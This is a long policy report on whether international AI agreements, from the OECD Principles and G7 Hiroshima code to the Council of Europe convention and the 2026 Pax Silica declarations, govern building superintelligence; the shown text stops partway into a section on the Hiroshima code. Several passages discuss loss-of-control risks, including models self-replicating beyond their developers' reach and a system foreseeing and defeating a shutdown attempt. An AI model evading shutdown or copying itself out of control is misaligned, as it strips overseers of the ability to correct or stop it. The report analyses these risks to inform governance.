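# What existing international agreements on AI say about building superintelligence

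## The agreements and the questions to ask of each

Since 2019, governments have agreed a series of international texts on artificial intelligence. The best known are the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that sets policy standards; the G7's Hiroshima Process; the declarations of the AI summits that began in 2023; and a treaty from the Council of Europe, the 46-member human-rights organisation in Strasbourg. These texts cover bias, privacy, transparency, safety testing and many other subjects. None settles whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and none names a body to decide.

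That absence is harder to check than it sounds because the texts differ in legal weight and use different words for similar things, and because the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general since September 2026.

### Superintelligence and frontier AI

The definition above follows the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risk. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to its explanatory paragraph, leading AI companies aim to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

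Other definitions of superintelligence set different bars. The institute's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets the bar at "most" cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify while still failing at a large share of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher bar, defining superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It also distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains and which would probably arrive first. A treaty drafter would have to choose among these definitions, and the choice would change which systems the treaty covered.

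"Frontier AI" is a relative term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, it mainly means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. A frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier now, while the bar for superintelligence stays fixed because it measures machines against people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Hardin quotes, thinks frontier systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years, but treats superintelligence as a further step that first needs a scientific answer on how to design AI that cannot harm people.

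The term "frontier model" has no upper limit on capability, though. If a company built a superintelligent general-purpose model, it would also be a frontier model, and any commitment about frontier models would apply to it. A clause can therefore apply to superintelligence even if it doesn't contain the word.

### Treaties, soft law and what a signature does

An instrument is a text that states or international bodies adopt to guide conduct. Some instruments are treaties, which create duties in international law. The rest are soft law, which carries political weight: a government that ignores it may damage its reputation but breaks no legal obligation. Whether an instrument is a treaty depends on whether the governments meant to bind themselves, not on its title, and the wording usually makes this clear. Treaties often use "shall" and end with clauses on ratification and entry into force,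 while declarations tend to use "should", "encourage" and "recognise".

A state normally joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs the treaty, which formally approves the text but does not yet oblige the state to carry it out. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a signatory must not act in the meantime to defeat the treaty's purpose. The state later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and thereby agrees to be bound once the treaty is in force. A treaty usually enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it. A country that has signed an AI treaty may therefore not yet have to carry it out.

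In soft law, governments "adhere" to an OECD recommendation and "endorse" or "sign" a summit declaration. The OECD lists governments that adhere to a recommendation as adherents, whether or not they are members of the organisation. Signing a declaration is a much smaller commitment than signing a treaty, and no ratification follows. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the result as political cooperation without treaty-like obligations, in which any specific measure depends on later decisions by the participants.

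That declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the minerals, chips, energy and other inputs AI depends on. The effort began in December 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), and its founding text is the *Pax Silica Declaration*. A second text, on AI opportunity, followed in June 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports 35 signatories, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes the text as committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The table lists all three alongside the older instruments.

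| Date | Instrument | Legal force | How governments join |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019, revised May 2024 | OECD AI Principles | Soft law | Adherence |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Soft law | Adoption by UNESCO's member states |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct | Soft law | Agreement among the G7 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Soft law | Endorsement at the summit |
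| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Soft law | Endorsement at the summit |
| September 2024 (opening for signature) | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Treaty | Signature, then ratification |
| September 2024 | UN Global Digital Compact | Soft law | Adoption by the UN General Assembly |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Soft law | Endorsement at the summit |
| December 2025 | *Pax Silica Declaration* | Soft law | Signature |
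| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Soft law | Endorsement at the summit |
| June 2026 | Pax Silica declaration on AI opportunity | Soft law | Signature |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | Soft law | Signature |

One row in twelve is a treaty.

### Five questions

The same five questions work for every row, and for whatever governments sign next.

1. Does superintelligence appear in the text, by name or by description?
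2. Does the text cover development, including training and internal use, or only use?
3. What does it exclude?
4. Whom does it bind?
5. Does it forbid building superintelligence, permit it or set conditions on it, or name someone to decide?

If an agreement doesn't answer the last question, this report calls it silent, meaning that it contains no rule, condition or decision procedure on whether superintelligence should be built. It may still contain plenty on related subjects.

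When the open letter appeared, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that it had no details on how a ban would work, as the Center for AI Safety reported. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have since drafted a full agreement, which shows what full answers to all five questions look like. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

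The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has superintelligence in its title, and its stated purpose is to prevent it. The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a computer performs while training a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and better algorithms will make a model trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable over time. Two models already public in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, would have exceeded the limit, at roughly four and five times the permitted amount. A rule aimed at superintelligence can therefore restrict models far less capable than that. Likewise, in an agreement that never mentions superintelligence, a limit on computing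 power may be the clause most worth reading.

The draft covers development from its earliest stages. It restricts research that advances AI toward superintelligence, and it bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. A duty that began only when the public got access would come too late, because a company can train a system and use it for its own research without ever selling it. Scher and colleagues worry about this stage in particular, since AI that automates AI research might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years.

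Exclusions can undo a broad rule. The draft exempts AI applications already in use and small training runs. In other agreements, the two exclusions to look for are the national-security exemption, which covers security or defence activities, and the research exemption, which covers systems still in research and development that their makers have not yet made available for use. Any superintelligent system would at first fall under the research exemption, and one built by a military would also fall under the national-security exemption.

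Whom an agreement binds depends partly on its legal form and partly on which states join. A treaty binds states, and generally affects companies only through the national laws that implement it. Soft law can address developers directly, as the Hiroshima code of conduct does, but it cannot oblige them to comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a US–Chinese pact without global enforcement would hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Those are guesses, and the first depends on the size of the gap between the two countries. But they explain why the draft makes the two countries the first members of its governing council and aims for every other state to join.

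The draft also makes that council the decision-maker. The open letter names two conditions for lifting the ban but nobody to judge whether they are met. Adopted agreements are more likely to contain a conditional commitment, which is weaker than what either the draft or the letter proposes. It is a promise not to develop or deploy a system if its developer cannot keep stated risks within limits. One such risk is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Such a promise may well cover superintelligence without naming it. Its effect depends on who sets the limits and who checks that developers stay within them.

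### Why a word search misleads

Searching each text for "superintelligence" misses the clauses on frontier models, computing thresholds and loss of control. Since the autumn of 2026, it also turns up unrelated texts.

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He hoped the rest of the world's documents would follow, and in the same speech he rejected global control of the technology (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). An executive order a week later made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

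The order changed the name, but Dickey points out in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new one. Compton gives the official term as two words and Dickey as one, so readers cannot rely on the spelling to distinguish the American name for AI from the older idea of superintelligence.

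The San Francisco Declaration shows the effect on an international text. Ten governments signed it on 15 November 2026, about two weeks before the science adviser's 60 days ran out. They were the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which is based on the State Department's press release, says the declaration aims to secure "SI supply chains". That phrase is not in the one sentence of the declaration that the article quotes in full, so it may come partly from the department's summary.

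The State Department's account uses "SI" to mean AI throughout. The term covers ordinary things: software, materials, components, manufacturing know-how, ports, transport, communications and energy networks. One of the five working groups that the governments propose would deal with adoption of SI across key economic sectors, and no economy can adopt superintelligence, because it does not yet exist. Radar Digital describes the same group as concerned with the adoption of artificial intelligence. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also uses "AI supply chains". The initiative's founding text of December 2025, written before the renaming, refers to "artificial intelligence (AI)" and the global AI supply chain.

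Of the five questions, the declaration satisfies only the one about naming superintelligence. It concerns the inputs to AI and creates no treaty-like duty for its ten signatories. Published accounts of it mention no limit on how capable the resulting systems may become and nobody to set one. If anything, it would help those building superintelligence, since they would need a secure supply of chips, minerals and power. If the eventual US legal definition of "super intelligence" includes a capability threshold, American texts signed after it is adopted will need a closer reading than this one does.

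## The Council of Europe convention: duties, bans and public debate

Of the twelve instruments, only the Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a treaty. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, as number 225 in its treaty series. The Council's member states negotiated the text with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. In an accompanying explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters comment on each article. The report is good evidence of what the drafters intended, though it does not settle what the treaty means in law.

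Neither document mentions superintelligence or human extinction. Article 16(4), on bans, and Article 19, on public debate, come close to addressing the subject, but it is easy to read too much into them.

### Purpose, definition and principles

Under Article 1, activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems should be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty adds no new rights. Each party (a state that has ratified it, or the EU) must apply its existing human-rights obligations to AI. The explanatory report states that the drafters did not intend to regulate AI technologies as such. The treaty therefore deals with AI's effects on people and institutions, and does not limit how capable a system may be.

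The convention's definition of AI also sets no upper limit on capability, so it covers a spam filter and would cover a superintelligence. Article 2 includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that may influence physical or virtual environments. The drafters took this wording from the OECD, partly so that different agreements would use the same terms, and they wanted it abstract enough to still apply as technology changed.

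The treaty also covers development, with exceptions. The drafters' examples of lifecycle activities include planning, design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment and retirement. Article 3 excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and it lets parties exclude national security.

Articles 4 to 13 of the convention contain the general duties and principles.

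| Article | Subject | What each party must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human rights | Have measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human-rights obligations |
| 5 | Democracy and the rule of law | Seek to stop the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and courts; seek to protect public debate and the free forming of opinions |
| 6 | General approach | Implement the principles below in a way that suits its legal system |
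| 7 | Dignity and autonomy | Have measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Ensure adequate requirements for both, suited to the context and the risks |
| 9 | Accountability | Ensure accountability for adverse impacts |
| 10 | Equality | Have measures to secure equality and non-discrimination, and to overcome inequalities |
| 11 | Privacy | Protect privacy and personal data |
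| 12 | Reliability | Promote, as appropriate, reliable systems and trust in their outputs |
| 13 | Safe innovation | Enable, as appropriate, supervised environments for developing and testing AI |

These duties are less firm than they look. Most of them oblige a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its present laws are good enough can keep them unchanged. Administrative measures can also be enough. The drafters kept the principles general so that governments could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed.

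Articles 7 and 8 are the most relevant to loss of control. The drafters write in their commentary on Article 7 that individual autonomy requires people to have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives. People would not have that control over a system that nobody could stop. The drafters suggest in their commentary on Article 8 that oversight could include continuous monitoring of developing capabilities, and they encourage parties to make sure that systems have effective human oversight from the design stage on. Article 5 is less relevant because its first paragraph is about people using AI to undermine institutions, and a system that had escaped control would have no user.

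Of the ten articles, Article 13 deals most directly with AI development. Its drafters observe that some AI risks can be dealt with effectively only at the design stage. Yet the article has the softest wording of the ten, since it only calls on parties to enable supervised testing.

### Remedies and risk management

Article 14 requires parties to offer accessible and effective remedies when AI violates someone's human rights, to the extent that their existing international obligations require them. Affected people must get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. They must also be able to complain to an authority. These measures do little for someone who objects to a system that a company is still planning, because they are meant for people whom a system has already affected.

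Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights, and the explanatory report's commentary on it comes closest in either document to a rule against loss of control. The explanatory report says that where an AI system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the safeguards should include human oversight. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and should respond to its human operator. A superintelligent system that failed those conditions would be poorly suited to such decisions. But the commentary is not binding and concerns systems that make decisions about people, so it would not stop a company from training a superintelligent system.

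Article 16 covers risk more broadly. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider how severe and probable the harm is, and must be applied repeatedly throughout a system's life. They must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes. The drafters add that the harm's duration and reversibility also matter, and that testing may include giving independent auditors access.

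A government could use this framework to assess the risk of extinction, since the right to life is among the human rights at stake and no harm is less reversible. But Article 16 sets no level of risk at which a developer must halt, so it contains no conditional commitment. The drafters left such choices to the parties, assuming that each knows its own legal, political and technological circumstances best. That is reasonable for software that allocates welfare benefits, but much less so for a system whose failure would cross borders, because the neighbours of a careless government would share the danger without any say in the decision.

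### The clause on bans

Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The duty is only to assess, so a government that examines a use and decides against a ban has complied. The duty also applies only to uses that the government itself considers incompatible. The explanatory report confirms that each party makes that judgment and decides whether the use calls for a ban or something milder. The drafters say a government should consider a ban only where a use poses an unacceptable risk, may first look for ways to mitigate that risk, and should schedule reviews so that it can lift the ban later.

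Earlier drafts went further. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated July of that year, would have required parties to take whatever measures were needed to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban". The December draft from the Council of Europe (2023) kept the same words, but in square brackets, which mark unsettled text. By the following spring, the text required parties only to consider a ban.

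The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, tried to reverse this. In a draft opinion, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), its rapporteur, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, proposed restoring the duty to create mechanisms. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's executive body, adopted the treaty a month later with the weaker wording.

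A "use" probably does not include building a system. The treaty has a broad phrase for everything from design to retirement, "activities within the lifecycle", which the drafters used throughout the text but not in this clause. The preamble lists design, development, use and decommissioning separately. The French version, which is equally authoritative, has *utilisations*, which is no broader. The July and December drafts and the Assembly's proposal also refer to "certain uses", so the narrow wording stayed the same through every attempt to strengthen or weaken the rest of the clause.

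The choice also fits what governments wanted. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiations from interviews with people involved. Civil society groups pressed for clear obligations on early research and development, arguing that without them developers could create harmful systems unobserved. Officials generally resisted because they feared stifling innovation. They wanted the treaty to focus on use and deployment, where they thought the risks to rights arise. That view explains the text, but it is hard to hold about superintelligence if the danger might begin inside the laboratory.

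The word "uses" still leaves a government some ways to restrict development. A company that has an existing model design its successor is using that model, and a party could consider banning that use. Scher and colleagues worry about this kind of automated research. A party could also ban every use of a superintelligent system, which would leave companies free to build one but with little commercial reason to. The treaty also doesn't prevent a government from banning development under its own law, since Article 22 lets parties protect people more widely than the treaty requires. All three options depend on a government that already wants to act.

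### The clause on public debate

Under Article 19, each party must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI systems are duly considered, as appropriate, through public discussion and consultation with interested groups. The discussion should cover social, economic, legal, ethical and environmental implications.

The wording of Article 19 is not limited to uses of AI. Whether anyone should build superintelligence is an important question about AI on any ordinary reading, and the drafters say in the explanatory report that they also had in mind issues from the early stages of design. Article 19 therefore fits the question better than any other clause in the treaty.

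It also requires very little, because the words "as appropriate" let each government choose the topics, frequency and format. The drafters suggest methods such as surveys, citizen juries, deliberative polling, expert panels and public hearings, but none is mandatory. A government that consulted widely on AI in schools and hiring, but never on superintelligence, could say that it had complied.

The treaty also doesn't specify what should happen to the results of these discussions. The December 2023 Council of Europe draft included a bracketed sentence that would have obliged parties to take the outcomes into due consideration when making AI policy. The secretariat proposed an alternative, under which the questions themselves would be "duly considered through public discussion". The final text follows that alternative and drops the duty on policymakers to weigh the outcome. In the commentary,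 the drafters recommend taking the public's views into account as far as possible.

The open letter of October 2025 proposes a ban on superintelligence that would be lifted only with strong public support. Citizens of countries that are party to the convention can cite Article 19 when they call for a debate on superintelligence, but the article doesn't give them a way to decide the matter or specify who would.

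### Public bodies and private companies

Article 3(1) determines how far these duties apply to the companies that build frontier AI. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as contractors. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose, and it must declare how it will do so. It can either apply Chapters II to VI (Articles 4 to 22) to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or voluntary, according to the explanatory report. It can change its declaration at any time.

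If a party opts for other measures, its duty to assess bans does not automatically cover what a company does with its own models.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed three such declarations in October 2026. Norway's is the simplest. When it signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification. Ukraine chose the other option in May 2025, promising other appropriate measures without naming any.

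The EU made its declaration when it ratified the convention in May 2026. The declaration is similar to Norway's but narrower. The EU will apply the same chapters to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, by implementing its AI Act. These activities do not include developing AI systems. A company that trained a superintelligence in Europe and ran it internally might count as using it. If the company only trained it, the declaration would not clearly apply, although the EU adds that its other laws may.

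The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan signed without making a declaration on private actors. Each would have to make one if it ratified.

### How the compromise came about

The July 2023 Council of Europe draft had one rule on scope for public and private bodies. By December the negotiators were considering three options. One kept the single scope. Another set full duties for public bodies and "appropriate steps" for private ones. The third had a single scope but let parties address private-sector risks progressively.

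The January 2024 meeting ended in stalemate. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States and allies including Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. They wanted companies covered only if their government opted them in, while the EU wanted companies covered unless a government opted out.

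Hoxtell traces the American position to domestic politics. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies, so US negotiators felt they could accept binding rules only on government use. A loose treaty mattered less to EU member states because the AI Act would bind their companies anyway, and many of them cared more about wide membership than strict terms. The negotiators adopted the opt-in model, and in return the European Commission secured a requirement that each party state its choice.

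According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the official justification was that legal systems differ around the world. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) objected that private entities develop and deploy many AI systems, so treating them differently "creates a significant loophole". The vote on its opinion was 66 to 0, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. Ævarsdóttir also complained about the process. She had attended several plenary meetings but could not join the drafting group, which settled the compromise on scope at the last stage and left the plenary no time for meaningful debate.

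"Loophole" is slightly too strong, because the convention requires parties to address private-sector risks and leaves open only how they do so. But for superintelligence the objectors have the stronger case, since private companies are building the frontier models. The concession may also have achieved little, as Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump.

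Nothing in the published drafts suggests that superintelligence played any part in this. The December 2023 draft doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, and neither do the July draft's articles on scope, risk and public consultation. None of the eleven amendments proposed by Ævarsdóttir's committee concerns them either. The serious risks listed in the explanatory report are discrimination, gender inequality, damage to democratic processes, harm to dignity or autonomy, and repression by states. The drafters do name the Bletchley Declaration among their inspirations, and they acknowledge that AI will bring challenges they could not yet foresee. The public record is incomplete because the drafting group met without outsiders and kept its documents confidential, so a delegation may still have raised superintelligence in the talks.

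### Follow-up and amendment

No international body can punish a party for ignoring the convention. Once the treaty is in force, its parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, where they can discuss problems, share information about new technology and recommend interpretations. These recommendations are not binding, though the drafters expect parties to consider them in good faith. For example, the Conference could recommend that "uses" in Article 16(4) include using AI to develop more advanced AI.

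Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it is applying the treaty to public bodies and private actors. It must also have an independent and impartial domestic oversight mechanism, which the drafters accept may be part of a government body. Parties that disagree about what the treaty means must negotiate or use another peaceful method. The treaty has no court and no fines, and a party can leave on roughly three months' notice. Domestic courts may be more useful. Hoxtell expects that national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, can use the convention as a benchmark when they apply existing human-rights law.

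Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about aspects of AI that could significantly affect human rights or democracy, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The convention's exclusion for research does not remove this duty. A government that learned of an alarming result in a company's unreleased model would therefore have a treaty basis for warning the other parties, although "as appropriate" gives it considerable discretion not to.

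Adding a rule on development would take few words. If Article 16(4) referred to "activities within the lifecycle" instead of "uses", and negotiators also narrowed the research exclusion, the duty to assess bans would extend to training. Reaching agreement would be harder. Any party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference may propose an amendment, but it takes effect only if the Committee of Ministers approves it and every party then accepts it.

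The drafters intended this procedure mainly for minor technical changes and expected states to make major ones through amending protocols, which are further treaties that change the original. The preamble also allows for supplementary instruments on specific issues. States could write one on the development of superintelligence and make it binding only on those that ratified it, so a willing group could go ahead without the rest. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join the convention itself only by invitation and with the consent of every existing party.

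## The voluntary standards: the OECD AI Principles and the G7 Hiroshima Process

The OECD and G7 AI standards are soft law, so no government has to ratify them and no company has to obey them. But they cover more than the Council of Europe convention does, because they apply to private companies at every stage of development and have no exemptions for research or national security. The G7's code of conduct also describes some ways of developing advanced AI as "not acceptable".

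### What a recommendation commits a government to

The OECD AI Principles are part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the OECD's Council adopted on 22 May 2019. The Recommendation was the first standard on AI agreed between governments. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

The OECD AI Principles are set out in a recommendation, which has no legal force. By contrast, a decision of the OECD Council binds every member that does not abstain, and an international agreement concluded within the organisation binds its parties. The OECD describes a recommendation as a political commitment and expects adherents to "do their best to implement" it. The main follow-up is a report to the Council every few years from the OECD's Digital Policy Committee on how adherents are implementing the recommendation.

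*Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's website, defends this arrangement on the grounds that countries differ, and that each can adapt non-binding principles to its own conditions at a manageable pace. Wording from non-binding principles can also later become part of binding law. The European Union and the Council of Europe, for example, both drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system for their binding rules.

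The five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The Council recommends that governments promote them and calls on all "AI actors" to put them into practice. AI actors are the people and organisations that play an active part in a system's lifecycle, which begins with planning. A company would therefore be an AI actor as soon as it began planning to train a superintelligence.

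Much of the rest of the Recommendation favours building AI. It calls on governments to consider investing in AI research, to encourage private investment, and to promote policies that help systems move from research to deployment. This support is limited to "trustworthy" AI, which an uncontrollable system would presumably not be. In the preamble, the Council recognises that "a well-informed whole-of-society public debate is necessary" to gain the benefits of AI while limiting its risks. But none of the later provisions calls on governments to hold that debate, so the Recommendation is weaker on this point than Article 19 of the Council of Europe convention, which itself imposes only a weak duty.

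### Override, repair and decommission

The OECD AI Principles come closest to addressing loss of control in Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. Under its second paragraph, mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems as needed if the systems "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

The wording dates from the May 2024 revision. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, list it as one of three new provisions. The other two concern misinformation and information integrity. They also found that the revision replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" in Principle 1.2. Both changes brought the text closer to addressing AI that people cannot stop.

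Principle 1.4(b) is about overriding, repairing or decommissioning a system, so it still presupposes that someone has already built one. The OECD's definition of the lifecycle puts retirement last and places the decision to retire a system in the operation and monitoring phase. The clause also covers systems that are not on sale, since a developer could shut down and delete a model halfway through training. But by then the developer has already decided to build it, and the principle contains no test for that decision.

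A more demanding reading is possible, because the mechanisms should be "in place", which suggests that they should exist before anything goes wrong. On this reading, a developer should not build a system that can outwit its operators until the developer has a way to override it. Two other provisions support this reading. Principle 1.4(a) states that AI systems should be safe throughout their lifecycle and should not pose unreasonable safety risks. Principle 1.5(c) calls for risk management at each phase of the lifecycle, which includes planning. A government could cite all three provisions when it asks a company to show how it would stop a superintelligent system before training one.

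This is the best argument against building superintelligence that the OECD text supports, but it has weak points. The words "as appropriate" leave the need for a mechanism open to judgment. "Undue" harm implies that some harm is acceptable, without indicating how much. The principle also does not specify what to do if no mechanism would work, which is the case that worries people about superintelligence. A developer could reply in good faith that it can cut the power to its data centre, and the principle does not require it to show that this would work against a system that had foreseen the attempt.

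The OECD had a reason for stopping there. According to *Evolving with innovation*, which its authors wrote in their own name, the Principles deal with tangible risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The OECD considers those scenarios elsewhere, in its work on likely medium-term developments. For example, the OECD (2023) held a closed workshop with AI technologists and other experts on the risks of possible future developments in AI, as part of an initiative on emerging global existential risks. It was therefore already considering the subject before it revised the Principles in 2024.

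That division of labour suits a standard that dozens of governments are supposed to apply to products already in use, but it works badly for deciding whether to build something, because that decision is useful only while the scenario is still hypothetical.

The OECD updated its definition of AI in November 2023 and revised the Principles more widely in May 2024. Its 2026 copy of the Recommendation lists no later changes. The next report on whether the text is still relevant is due by May 2029, although the Council can act sooner.

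In February 2026, the OECD issued its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI. The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean a company's continuing work to find, prevent and reduce harm connected with its business, and to account for how it does so. The OECD already had similar guidance for industries such as mining and clothing, and the new document extends the method to AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists the new guidance among the initiatives that the G7 questionnaire, described below, aligns with. The guidance does not change the wording of the Principles.

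Due diligence also connects AI companies to an existing complaints system. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises make due diligence a central requirement. Governments that adhere to them run national contact points, where people can complain about a company's conduct. A contact point can mediate and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order a company to stop anything.

### The Hiroshima principles and code

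The G7 governments began the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, when generative AI was spreading quickly. That October their leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, and the G7 (2023) promised to review both to keep them fit for purpose.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* have the same eleven headings. The code has more detail under each heading, and only the code lists specific risks. The code is voluntary guidance that the G7 wants organisations to follow while governments work out more lasting rules.

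Both texts apply to "advanced AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones, including foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes). Like "frontier AI", the term has no upper limit, so it would cover a superintelligence. Organisations should apply the code at every stage, from design to use. Eight of its actions are relevant to whether and how a company might build such a system.

| Action | What developers should do | Bearing on superintelligence |
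|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development and deployment | Applies during training and lists relevant risks |
| 2 | Monitor for incidents, misuse and emerging risks after deployment | Begins too late to affect a decision to build |
| 3 | Publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new releases | Misses a model that a company keeps for its own use |
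| 4 | Share information on dangerous capabilities, including with public authorities | Could give governments early warning |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose risk-management policies | Lets each developer set its own limits |
| 6 | Protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other assets | Makes theft and unsanctioned release less likely |
| 8 | Prioritise research on reducing risks | Does not make building wait for the results |
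| 9 | Prioritise advanced AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges | Encourages building |

Actions 7, 10 and 11 cover the labelling of AI-generated content, technical standards, and the handling of data.

Action 4 covers "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and applies across the lifecycle, so a company that finds an alarming ability in an unreleased model should tell the relevant authorities. The phrase "as appropriate" weakens it, as it does the convention's similar duty on governments to warn one another. Action 4 is still more useful than it looks, because a duty to report matters most when it falls on the company, which usually learns of the danger before any government does.

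Most of the material relevant to loss of control is in Action 1. There, the G7 says developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before deployment. The G7 also lists risks they should pay attention to, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

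Self-replication would defeat the mechanisms in the OECD's Principle 1.4, because shutting down a model would achieve little if it had already copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control. Models that train other models could lead to the automated AI research that worries Scher and colleagues. In 2023, the G7 thus identified two ways that people could lose control of AI, though it did not use the term "loss of control".

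Organisations only "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate", and to work with others on assessing and mitigating them. A developer that had its models train their successors, studied the results, added safeguards and carried on would still be following the code. Action 1 sets no level of risk at which the training should stop.

The harms on the list are also modest in scale. The widest is a chain reaction that affects up to a whole city, field of activity or community. The drafters probably weren't thinking about human extinction, since they listed a city first, although "community" could be stretched to include all of humanity.

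### How close "not acceptable" comes to a ban

A more forceful sentence comes before the eleven actions. Under it, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that undermine democratic values, help terrorists or criminals, do particular harm to some people or communities, or create "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The sentence describes all of these as "not acceptable". The guiding principles contain almost the same sentence.

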